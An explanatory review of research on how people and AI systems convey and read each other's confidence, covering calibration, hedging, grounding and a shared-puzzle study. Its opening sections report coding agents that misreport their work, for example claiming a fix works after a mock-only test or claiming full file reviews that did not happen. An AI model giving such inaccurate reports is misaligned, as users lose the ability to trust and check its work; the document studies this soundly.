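# How much a human and an AI can know about each other's uncertainty during a shared task

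## What it means to know how sure someone else is

When a person and an AI system work on a task together, neither can check everything the other does. The person has to choose which of the system's answers to accept and which to look into. The system can stop and ask, or carry on with its best guess. Good choices depend on each side's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to being right about a particular answer or action, and on how well the other side can judge that confidence. Psychologists and linguists have studied this problem between people for decades, but research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, is recent. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found no papers from before 2022 on how these models put uncertainty into words.

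Programmers now face this problem daily. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer, then reports what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent had rebuilt a plugin that hung on startup. The agent ran a test, which passed in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that the plugin "should start normally". The test used a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, so it exercised none of the services the plugin would encounter in real use. The user tried the plugin straight away, and it hung.

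Before trying the work, the user had to decide whether to check it or move on. If p is the probability that the work is right, c is the time a check takes, and L is the time lost when a fault goes unnoticed, then a check that always finds the fault saves time on average when (1 − p) × L is greater than c. If a check takes five minutes and a missed fault would take up two hours later, the user should check whenever the chance of a fault is above about 4%.

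The hard part is estimating p, because the user had only the word "should" and the agent's report of success, and neither is much evidence alone. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. That is a reason not to take reports on trust, though it isn't a failure rate, since an agent can misdescribe work that succeeded. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks and compared their final reports with the logs. The agent left some of the requested files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

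### Who is unsure, and of what

Four quantities matter in an exchange like this one: how sure the user is, how sure the agent is, how sure the user thinks the agent is, and how sure the agent thinks the user is. Suppose the user had written at the start that the hang came from the initialisation call, but was only about 50% sure. An agent that treated the remark as settled would search only there. Suppose also that the agent would have put the chance of a normal start at 60% if asked, while the user took "should start normally" to mean something closer to 90%. Each would then have misjudged how sure the other was, even though neither had lied.

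The user wants to know how sure the agent is in order to judge whether the plugin works. Even a user who correctly understood that the agent was 60% sure of a fix would be misled by relying on that estimate if the fixes the agent rates at 60% work only a third of the time.

What the doubt is about also matters. An agent may be unsure of a fact, such as why the plugin hangs, of what the user meant by the request, or of how much the user knows. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often agents get the first two wrong. It covers 16,118 episodes, drawn from 20,574 coding sessions, in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misread the code or the technical situation in 11.56% of the episodes and the request in 26.95% (an episode can count under more than one heading). In 44% of the misread requests,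 the developer had left a gap in the instructions and the agent filled it with something plausible. One agent built an infinite scroll where the developer wanted explicit page navigation.

An agent can often settle a doubt about the code by reading more of it or running a better test, but it has to ask the user which kind of pagination they had in mind. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) calls this gap in the request underspecification uncertainty, and notes that even the task may be unclear at the start of a conversation. A bare "60%" mixes the two kinds of doubt, so the user cannot tell from it whether to supply a missing detail or wait for a test result. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, likewise argue that one score is too coarse for an agent. They add that faulty tools and changing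 environments contribute uncertainty that examining the model itself cannot measure.

Doubt about a partner's ability affects who should have the final say. A user who knows little about plugins may be right to defer to an agent that is only 60% sure, and an agent should give more weight to a correction from the plugin's original developer than to a newcomer's hunch. Willingness to cooperate also matters, because a competent partner that gains by sounding sure may misstate its confidence. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points to models of trust that separate beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about its willingness to cooperate.

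### Calibration and discrimination

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes two separate ways to judge how good a person's or machine's confidence is. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. A calibrated adviser is correct on 70% of answers given with 70% confidence, and the same holds at every confidence level c: P(correct | confidence = c) = c. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

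Take two advisers who answer the same ten questions. Both get the first seven right and the last three wrong.

| | Steady adviser | Sorting adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven right answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence on the three wrong answers | 70% | 80% |
| Average confidence (accuracy is 70%) | 70% | 90.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.275 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors found by checking three answers | 0.9 on average | 3 |

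The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one groups the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The steady adviser's answers all fall in one bin, which has no gap. The sorting adviser's confidence is 5 points too low on seven answers and 80 points too high on three, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.275. The result depends on the choice of bins. If all ten answers go in a single bin, the sorting adviser's ECE falls to 0.205.

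The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, or AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The steady adviser ties on all of them and scores 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The sorting adviser gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair and scores 1.

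Now give the listener time to check three answers. With the steady adviser the listener can only pick at random, and will find 0.9 errors on average. With the sorting adviser the listener takes the three answers at 80% and finds every error, despite the far worse calibration. A listener who learns the sorting adviser's habits can even repair the numbers, by treating 80% as "probably wrong". Experience with the steady adviser is no help in choosing what to check. (It does help with other decisions, such as whether to hire the adviser at all.)

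In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that code written by the same model solved its task. Across 100 hard programming tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average of 73% when 35% of the solutions worked, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% when 22% did. Their AUROCs, which measure how well the estimates separated working solutions from failed ones, were 0.58 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then used Platt scaling, which passes the estimates through a fitted curve, to reduce GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. Such a curve leaves the estimates in the same order, so it doesn't help a programmer decide which solutions to inspect first. Newer models have since replaced both, but the math of this correction still applies.

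The same researchers also told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. GPT's confidence dropped by 0.11 on solutions that worked and 0.12 on solutions that failed, so its estimates were lower but no better at separating the two. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence dropped by 0.08 on solutions that worked and 0.16 on those that failed, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. That rise would mean it got better at telling them apart, though with only 100 tasks it could be chance.

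### What each side can observe

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. Elicited confidence is the number the model outputs when asked directly how confident it is. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to a possible next piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Steyvers and Peters conclude from studies up to 2025 that token probabilities usually distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones better than elicited confidence does.

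Most users have to judge an agent's certainty from the wording and length of its answer, its actions if they check them, its track record on similar work and sometimes a stated percentage. Wording is a loose guide even between people. Ulmer and colleagues review earlier experiments in which speakers and listeners used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. A hedge, meaning wording that signals doubt, can also be mere politeness. Someone quite certain that you are wrong may still write that you "might have misunderstood". Percentages can mislead too, because people round them and a listener can take 65% as more exact than the speaker intended. Length is a worse guide, since a long answer can sway a non-expert without being any more likely to be right.

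Actions are probably the best evidence when the user can inspect them. In the plugin case, the user would have found the mock client by opening the test. But inspecting actions takes time, which the user hoped to save by delegating, and in some tasks it is impossible, as in a puzzle whose board stays hidden from the person.

The model has the wording, questions and corrections in the user's messages as evidence of how sure the user is. People also judge each other's certainty by how long an answer takes, but Steyvers and Peters doubt that language models use this cue in the same way. Corrections are frequent, at least among programmers. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users of the agent Claude Code corrected its work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Their data came from *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions that Yang's and Tang's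 groups also used.

The remaining prompts, a little over half, drew no such objection, but that silence is hard to interpret. The user may have been satisfied, or may have thrown the work away or repaired it by hand. Tang and colleagues could not count those last two cases because they leave no trace in the conversation.

### Grounding and mutual theory of mind

People face the same ambiguity with each other, and *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives an influential account of how they deal with it. In grounding, partners establish the mutual belief that the listener has understood what was said "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Each contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one partner says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether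 she and her husband have a car, but he hasn't succeeded in asking the question until she has checked it with "have a car?" and he has replied "yeah". She then answers "no".

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding rather than relying on a lack of complaints. This evidence can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a next remark that fits, or continued attention. How much evidence people want depends on their purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit would have made the call pointless. Confirmation also takes effort, and partners try to keep their combined effort low. An agent that confirmed every detail of a throwaway script would be a nuisance, but the same questions might be welcome before a change to a live database.

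The medium changes what evidence each side has about the other's uncertainty. Working with a coding agent is in some ways more like exchanging letters than talking, because both sides can reread the messages but neither can see the other's face. If the user replies with a new request, it fits the conversation and so looks as if they have accepted the previous work, but they may not have run the code yet.

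Grounding is also limited because it ensures that the two parties understand each other, not that what they say is true. In the plugin case, the user and the agent could have agreed completely on what "start normally" meant, and the plugin would still have hung.

To establish common ground, each partner needs some idea of what the other has understood. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, and how sure it is, separately from one's own beliefs. An agent that is 90% sure of a diagnosis and assumes by default that the user is also 90% sure is not using theory of mind, even if the assumption happens to be right.

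Wang and Goel (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, extend the idea to cases where both sides form such pictures at once, and each shapes the other's through feedback. They divide the process into three stages. In the pagination case, the agent first forms the view that the user wants an infinite scroll. The user then sees the result and recognises what the agent assumed. Finally, the user objects, and the agent revises its view and should tell the user it has done so. Each partner can also form a view of how the other sees them. For example, a user who thinks "it takes me for an expert" may write differently because of that belief.

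This is more a framework for organising research than a tested theory, and the evidence behind it is about related questions. In one study, Wang and Goel's group put a virtual teaching assistant into an online class of about 376 students for ten weeks. Features of the students' questions, such as their length and readability, were associated with how intelligent and likeable the class found the assistant. This gives some support for inferring attitudes from wording, but the finding is about a whole class's impressions, not how sure any one student was.

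Their other study is relevant to the step from recognition to revision. In 20 interviews and a survey experiment with 198 people, the researchers showed students personality descriptions that an AI had supposedly written about them. Some of the descriptions were deliberately wrong. Some interviewees who received a wrong description decided there was some truth in it, and others blamed themselves for the error. A system that relies on its users to correct it would have received no correction from either group.

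## How people judge a model's confidence from its answers

Chatbots usually give an answer and some reasons for it, but no figure for how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's confidence reaches readers this way. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's confidence in its answer, then showed people the answer with the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People's estimates were much worse than the model's, which suggests that the explanations did not convey its confidence well.

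Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers rescaled the token probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to one, then took the most probable letter as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence. If C had the highest probability, at 0.46, the model's answer was C with 46% confidence. The third model, a small version of GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

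The researchers asked the model to explain its answer in a separate request. Readers saw the question and the explanation but none of the probabilities. The first experiment had 122 readers, all native English speakers living in the United States, and each judged 40 answers. The researchers had chosen questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

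The table gives expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect, and AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows results from a later step, in which the wording matched the model's confidence.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
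| GPT-4o, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, whichever model they were reading. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable in a subject were not detectably better at this.

People who read answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 also overestimated how accurate the answers were. The choice of questions may explain some of this for GPT-3.5, which got 63% of the full MMLU set right but only 55% of the selected questions. Even a reader who knew roughly how accurate it usually was would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain much for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was almost the same on both sets. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap nearly disappears, but the discrimination gap is the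 widest of the three.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had each model say it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident in an answer the surer the model said it was. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The longer explanations didn't help readers spot errors; AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

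A model can produce an explanation to suit any tone, which makes it harder for readers to judge its confidence. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to sound unsure of a correct answer about two carts that collide and stick together, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the trials from the second experiment where the phrase happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" at a confidence of 65% or below, "sure" above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. On those trials, the gap between the readers' AUROC and the model's was a third to two thirds smaller. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same trials, which inflates the result. But averaged over every pair of cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5's readers was still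 0.649, compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

Matching the model's wording to its confidence improved people's estimates but not their answers. In the exam part of the study, people chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Most of them knew too little physics or history to correct an answer, even when they had good reason to doubt it. A warning that the model is unsure is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or run a test.

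Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5 (2022), PaLM 2 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024), so the exact gaps may not hold for a current system. But later studies of how newer models word their doubts found that the wording was still a weak guide to the model's confidence, even with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What a hedge does to reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a partner's contribution when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A hedge helps only if it leads people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. Kim and colleagues (2024) studied replies that opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that such phrases changed both trust and reliance, and that small differences in phrasing mattered a good deal. Whether hedges make people more selective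 or just more cautious seems to depend on which answers the model hedges.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with only the first words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time after an assertive opening such as "I'm certain it's", and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time after a hedge. They never saw the answers, so they could only have been reacting to the phrases. The hedges would have helped them pick out wrong answers only if the model had hedged mainly on those. In a shared task, a model that hedges when its answer is right makes its partner doubt good work.

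Labels in the interface have a similar effect. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, and one gave a starting dose for a blood-pressure drug that was five times the recommended dose. Most screenshots included a factuality indicator, meant to help people assess the answer: a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or sources with a confident or doubtful sentence.

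People who saw a high-confidence sign rated the answer 3.77 for accuracy on a five-point scale, and those who saw a low-confidence sign rated it 3.62. Correct answers scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The sign therefore made as much difference as whether the answer was right, and neither made much. The researchers found no interaction between the two, meaning no evidence that a low-confidence sign hurt wrong answers more than correct ones. (Percentages earned the lowest trust of any indicator. Numerical confidence causes other difficulties in decision aids.)

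The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. After that, correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. People who know whether an answer is right don't need a sign of how likely it was to be right, so the indicator's small effect beforehand is the more serious problem. But the experiment measured people's impressions of a screenshot, and a low-confidence sign that barely changes a rating might still prompt someone to check a dose.

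The signs may have had so little effect partly because people disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who interpreted a confidence percentage in several ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct or as how closely the answer followed a source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A label of 85% will discourage a user from checking if they take it to mean "already checked", but may prompt them to check if they take it to mean "wrong about one time in seven".

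The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, but asking it for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. The most common was looking for more information online.

The meaning of a hedge also depends on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person judged the openings of AI replies in both of their languages. Participants relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" more routinely, which probably makes those phrases weaker evidence of doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in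 Japanese, but readers gave those hedges less weight.

Rathi and colleagues combined these results with the models' error rates. When GPT-4o used its most assertive wording, 11% of its answers were wrong in English and 15% in Japanese. People relied on such wording 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Multiplying the two rates gives a chance of about 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese that someone relies on an assertively worded answer that is wrong. No participant saw these wrong answers, so these figures are projections from two separate measurements. GPT-4o was also about four points less accurate overall in Japanese, so wording may not explain all of the difference in its error rates.

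### Why ordinary wording is a poor signal

Models often give no indication of doubt. Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to nine models available in 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. When asked only the question, the models mentioned certainty in just 5% of answers. This matters because readers relied on a plain "The answer is..." as often as on an assertive answer. When the researchers asked the models to express certainty or to reason step by step, 20% of answers included assertive phrases and 14% included hedges. The assertive answers were right more often than the hedged ones (53% against 32%), but they were still wrong almost half the time.

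Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, made similar measurements on newer models. They collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of phrases sounded and trained a small program to predict them, which let them compute an AUROC from an answer's wording alone. For GPT-5 mini, ordinary wording gave 0.54 on one set of factual questions and 0.57 on another, hardly better than guessing. When they asked the same model to state its confidence as a number, the AUROC rose to 0.74 and 0.79, so the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the wording did.

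GPT-5 mini did much better on a third set, SimpleQA, where its ordinary wording scored 0.76. The researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, which may have raised its score on questions this hard. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.47 on the same set.

Another approach is to compare the wording with the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Wording that matches is faithful. For *MetaFaith*, a 2025 study of 16 models, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) split each response into separate claims and had a language model rate how decisive each one sounded, from 0 to 1. To estimate internal confidence they asked the question 20 more times and counted how many of the new responses agreed with the claim. The faithfulness of a response is then

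1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims.

If a claim's wording conveys 0.9 confidence but only 12 of the 20 new responses support it, the model's confidence in it is 0.6, so the claim scores 0.7. The researchers scored a whole dataset by averaging over ten confidence bands with equal weight, so that a model couldn't score well just by being sure most of the time.

Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A model that always sounds completely sure would score about 0.5, because its confidence averages 0.5 across the bands. The models came close to this behavior, often answering decisively even when their repeated answers disagreed. The decisiveness ratings only roughly match a human reader's, with a correlation of about 0.67.

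Training may be partly responsible. After a model learns to predict text, developers commonly have people compare pairs of responses. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Zhou and colleagues gave an open-source reward model replies about capital cities that opened with different phrases. Plain statements received an average score of 4.03, assertive phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A language model trained on such scores would learn to drop its hedges and, to a lesser extent, its assertive phrases. In the GPT-3 family, the earlier versions used more hedges than assertive phrases, but the version trained on human preferences used more assertive phrases.

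The human choices behind these rewards show the same pattern, though less strongly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a bias against uncertainty. But hedged answers are wrong more often, so people may have rejected some of them for being wrong rather than for hedging.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause. A language model writes each word to fit the words before it, so once it has given an answer, the best-fitting explanation is one that supports it. This could produce assertive explanations even without preference training. The results in *MetaFaith* also suggest that preference training isn't the only cause. One of the models in the paper, Tulu 3 8B, scored 0.40 both before and after preference training.

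### Prompting and training for faithful hedges

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to say when it is uncertain. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the best such prompt for each dataset raised the models' average faithfulness to between 0.50 and 0.62, and the exact wording made little difference. In tests by Tao and colleagues, a similar instruction raised GPT-5 mini's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.60 on one set and from 0.57 to 0.67 on another. Both scores were still well below what the model achieved when it stated its confidence as a number.

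*MetaFaith* is named after its method, which uses a longer prompt written by another language model. The prompt describes the model being tested as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On one set of questions, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Accuracy was largely unaffected across the tests. Much of the improvement came from the hedging examples, since GPT-4o mini reached almost 0.69 with those alone. Human judges preferred responses from the full method to those from the simpler prompt 83% of the time.

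However, a model that worded every claim at a decisiveness of 0.5, whatever its confidence, would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. Its wording wouldn't help the user decide which claims to check. An average score near 0.75 therefore can't, on its own, distinguish a model that words its more confident claims more decisively from one that hedges every claim moderately.

Later work by two of the same researchers gives some reason to suspect the second. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed that a model might use "perhaps" differently from people, since a listener could still learn what it meant if the model always used the word at the same level of confidence. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets, and instructed them to hedge when uncertain. For each phrase,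 they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences containing that phrase.

The link between a model's phrases and its confidence was hard to learn. A listener who knew GPT-5's average confidence for each phrase on one kind of task would misjudge its confidence by about 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different kind of task. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro varied less, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases had nearly the same average confidence within each dataset, so telling them apart would have helped little.

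Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user of these models can probably learn more from whether an answer is hedged than from whether the hedge is "probably" or "I believe".

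They also tried a *MetaFaith*-style prompt on four of the models, and in all four it brought the average confidence levels behind different phrases closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread relative to the mean fell from 0.29 to 0.13. The prompt may make a model's tone more suitable on average while making its individual phrases less informative.

Models can also be trained to hedge, rather than prompted. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of hedged answers, and report that its calibration and discrimination both improved on several sets of questions. Faithful wording doesn't guarantee good calibration or discrimination, and techniques for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. When Liu and colleagues added two such techniques to a simple hedging prompt, faithfulness dropped below 0.3 in every test.

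### Learning a partner's habits over repeated rounds

Most of these experiments test people's first impressions. Over a longer collaboration, people can learn how reliable a particular partner is when it uses a given phrase. Zhou and colleagues studied this with a game adapted from work by Bansal and colleagues (2019) on mental models, which are people's beliefs about when an AI partner is likely to be right. Players answered 50 questions about capital cities with the help of an AI called Marvin. In each round they saw Marvin's answer, with an assertive phrase or a hedge, and chose to rely on it or look it up. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. They found out the result after every round.

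Each of the three versions of the game had 25 players. When Marvin was assertive only about right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Early on, they relied on 94% of the assertive answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and 1%. People can learn to use hedges very well if the hedges are reliable and they get regular feedback. Someone asking a chatbot questions they can't check would not get that feedback.

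In another version, Marvin was assertive about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and its phrases were reliable after that. Players chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. In the third version, Marvin instead hedged on five right answers early on. Players chose correctly in just 66% of the early rounds but 98% of the later ones. Early false confidence seems to have affected players for longer than early needless doubt.

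Zhou and colleagues say players relied too much on the overconfident Marvin, because they accepted 81% of its assertive answers in the early rounds, when 66% were right. But under the game's rules, relying on an answer gains points on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so a player who had only Marvin's phrases to go on should have accepted every assertive answer, even then. The more telling result is that players still lost points because of five confident errors after Marvin's phrases had become fully reliable.

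Warren and colleagues found a similar imbalance after a single answer. People's trust fell by 1.42 points on a five-point scale when they learned that the chatbot had been wrong, and rose by 0.45 when they learned that it had been right. Trust also fell further after a high-confidence sign than after a low-confidence one, perhaps partly because it had started higher.

False confidence also changed how players in Zhou and colleagues' game read Marvin's hedges. Players relied on the overconfident Marvin's hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the control condition, even though every answer he hedged on was wrong.

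## What happens when a person cannot see the AI's work

Marvin's partners found out after every round whether he had been right, but someone who can't see an AI system's work may have only its messages to judge by. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this situation in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a puzzle in which each partner sees something the other cannot.

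A human Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. An AI Worker sees the board and 24 available pieces, many of them similar, but cannot see the target. The Helper describes a piece in a text chat, and the Worker places one and reports back. Suppose the Helper asks for the pink spiral and the Worker has two, one turning clockwise and the other counter-clockwise. If the Worker places the wrong one and replies that it has placed the pink spiral, the Helper cannot tell that this is a mistake. The researchers call doubt about which object a description refers to referential uncertainty. They divide handling it into four steps: the Worker identifies the uncertainty and communicates it, and the Helper recognises it and acts on it.

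The conversations came from an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, described in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on a practice puzzle and four others. In half of the pairs, the Helper received pictures of the Worker's board as it changed. The other pairs got fewer puzzles right.

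Gergle and colleagues (2013) found that two people who lose a shared view make up for it with more confirmations and requests for clarification. But when GPT-4.1 was the Worker and the Helper couldn't see the board, the model asked for fewer clarifications, people made fewer corrections, and each side mostly accepted what the other said. The model did no better when the roles were swapped. One human Worker asked "is that right?", and the model replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next piece.

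### How well the Worker's confidence tracks its errors

To identify its uncertainty, the Worker needs to estimate its chance of being wrong. Poelitz and colleagues tested three estimates on 554 of GPT-4.1's placements, 53% of which were right. One is the token probability of the piece's number in the command the model writes to place it, such as "PLACE piece #13 at (1,2)". Another is the model's elicited belief. To measure this, the researchers sent the model the same conversation in a separate request and had it divide its confidence among all 24 pieces instead of placing one. The elicited belief is the probability it gave to the piece it had originally placed.

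| Confidence in the placed piece | Average | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Token probability after temperature scaling | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Elicited belief | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The token probabilities were badly overconfident, averaging 97% on placements that were right about half the time. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the model's score for each piece by a constant T before turning the scores into probabilities:

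pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/T)

A larger T makes the probabilities more even. The best value here was 16.5, which is very large. At that value, the odds between two pieces whose scores differ by 5 would drop from 148 to 1 to about 1.35 to 1.

The elicited belief needed no such correction. It also had the highest AUROC, but at 0.65 its discrimination was still weak, and its lead over the raw token probabilities was only 0.003, well within the margin of error. Its advantages are therefore its calibration and its availability for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose token probabilities the researchers could not get.

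The best measure of uncertainty may differ between models. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared the probabilities a model states with probabilities estimated by sampling its response many times. The sampled probabilities were better calibrated for GPT-4.1-mini, while the stated ones were better calibrated for GPT-5.4-nano.

### Vague instructions and look-alike pieces

A single probability leaves out how the model divides the rest of its belief. To measure how spread out the whole belief is, Poelitz and colleagues used its entropy:

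H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to piece i, and belief entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when one piece has all the probability, 0.69 when two pieces have half each, and 3.18 when all 24 are equally likely.

The researchers replayed the recorded conversations to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with the Helper's last message changed. The most detailed version gave the piece's number, colour and pattern. Less detailed versions dropped the number and then the pattern, and the vaguest was just "Place the next piece." For GPT-4.1, belief entropy rose from 1.29 nats with the most detailed message (equivalent to an even split over about 3.6 pieces) to 2.77 nats with the vaguest (about 16 pieces), and the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Entropy rose faster for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and they became much more likely to place nothing.

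So the models' reported doubt responds to vagueness. The lower figure is odd, though, because the message gave the number of the piece and GPT-4.1 made no errors, yet its stated belief was still spread over several pieces. Entropy can show that one instruction is vaguer than another, but it doesn't give the chance of a mistake.

Next, the researchers kept the instruction fixed and changed the available pieces. They compared the original set with an easier one that had nothing resembling the target and a harder one that had five look-alikes. Going from the easiest set to the hardest raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points at each of the two steps, depending on the model and on whether it saw images of the pieces or read descriptions of them. Entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats a step, roughly a fifth of the effect of vagueness. The models were also no more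 likely to hold back from placing a piece, except for GPT-5.5 when it read descriptions.

Entropy barely moved because the models tended to settle on one piece rather than divide their belief between the target and its look-alikes. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to the target, 0.10 to each of three other pieces, and nothing to a look-alike, for an entropy of 0.94. If it split the 0.70 equally between the target and the look-alike, entropy would rise to 1.43. If it gave the whole 0.70 to the look-alike, entropy would stay at 0.94, because entropy doesn't depend on which piece has which probability. The model would look as sure as before even though its placement was wrong.

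The measurements with images fit this account. When the look-alikes were added, the piece with the highest probability changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike, compared with 15% expected by chance. The highest probability fell by 0.07 when the top piece changed and by 0.06 when it did not, so the model's confidence dropped only slightly more when it switched pieces.

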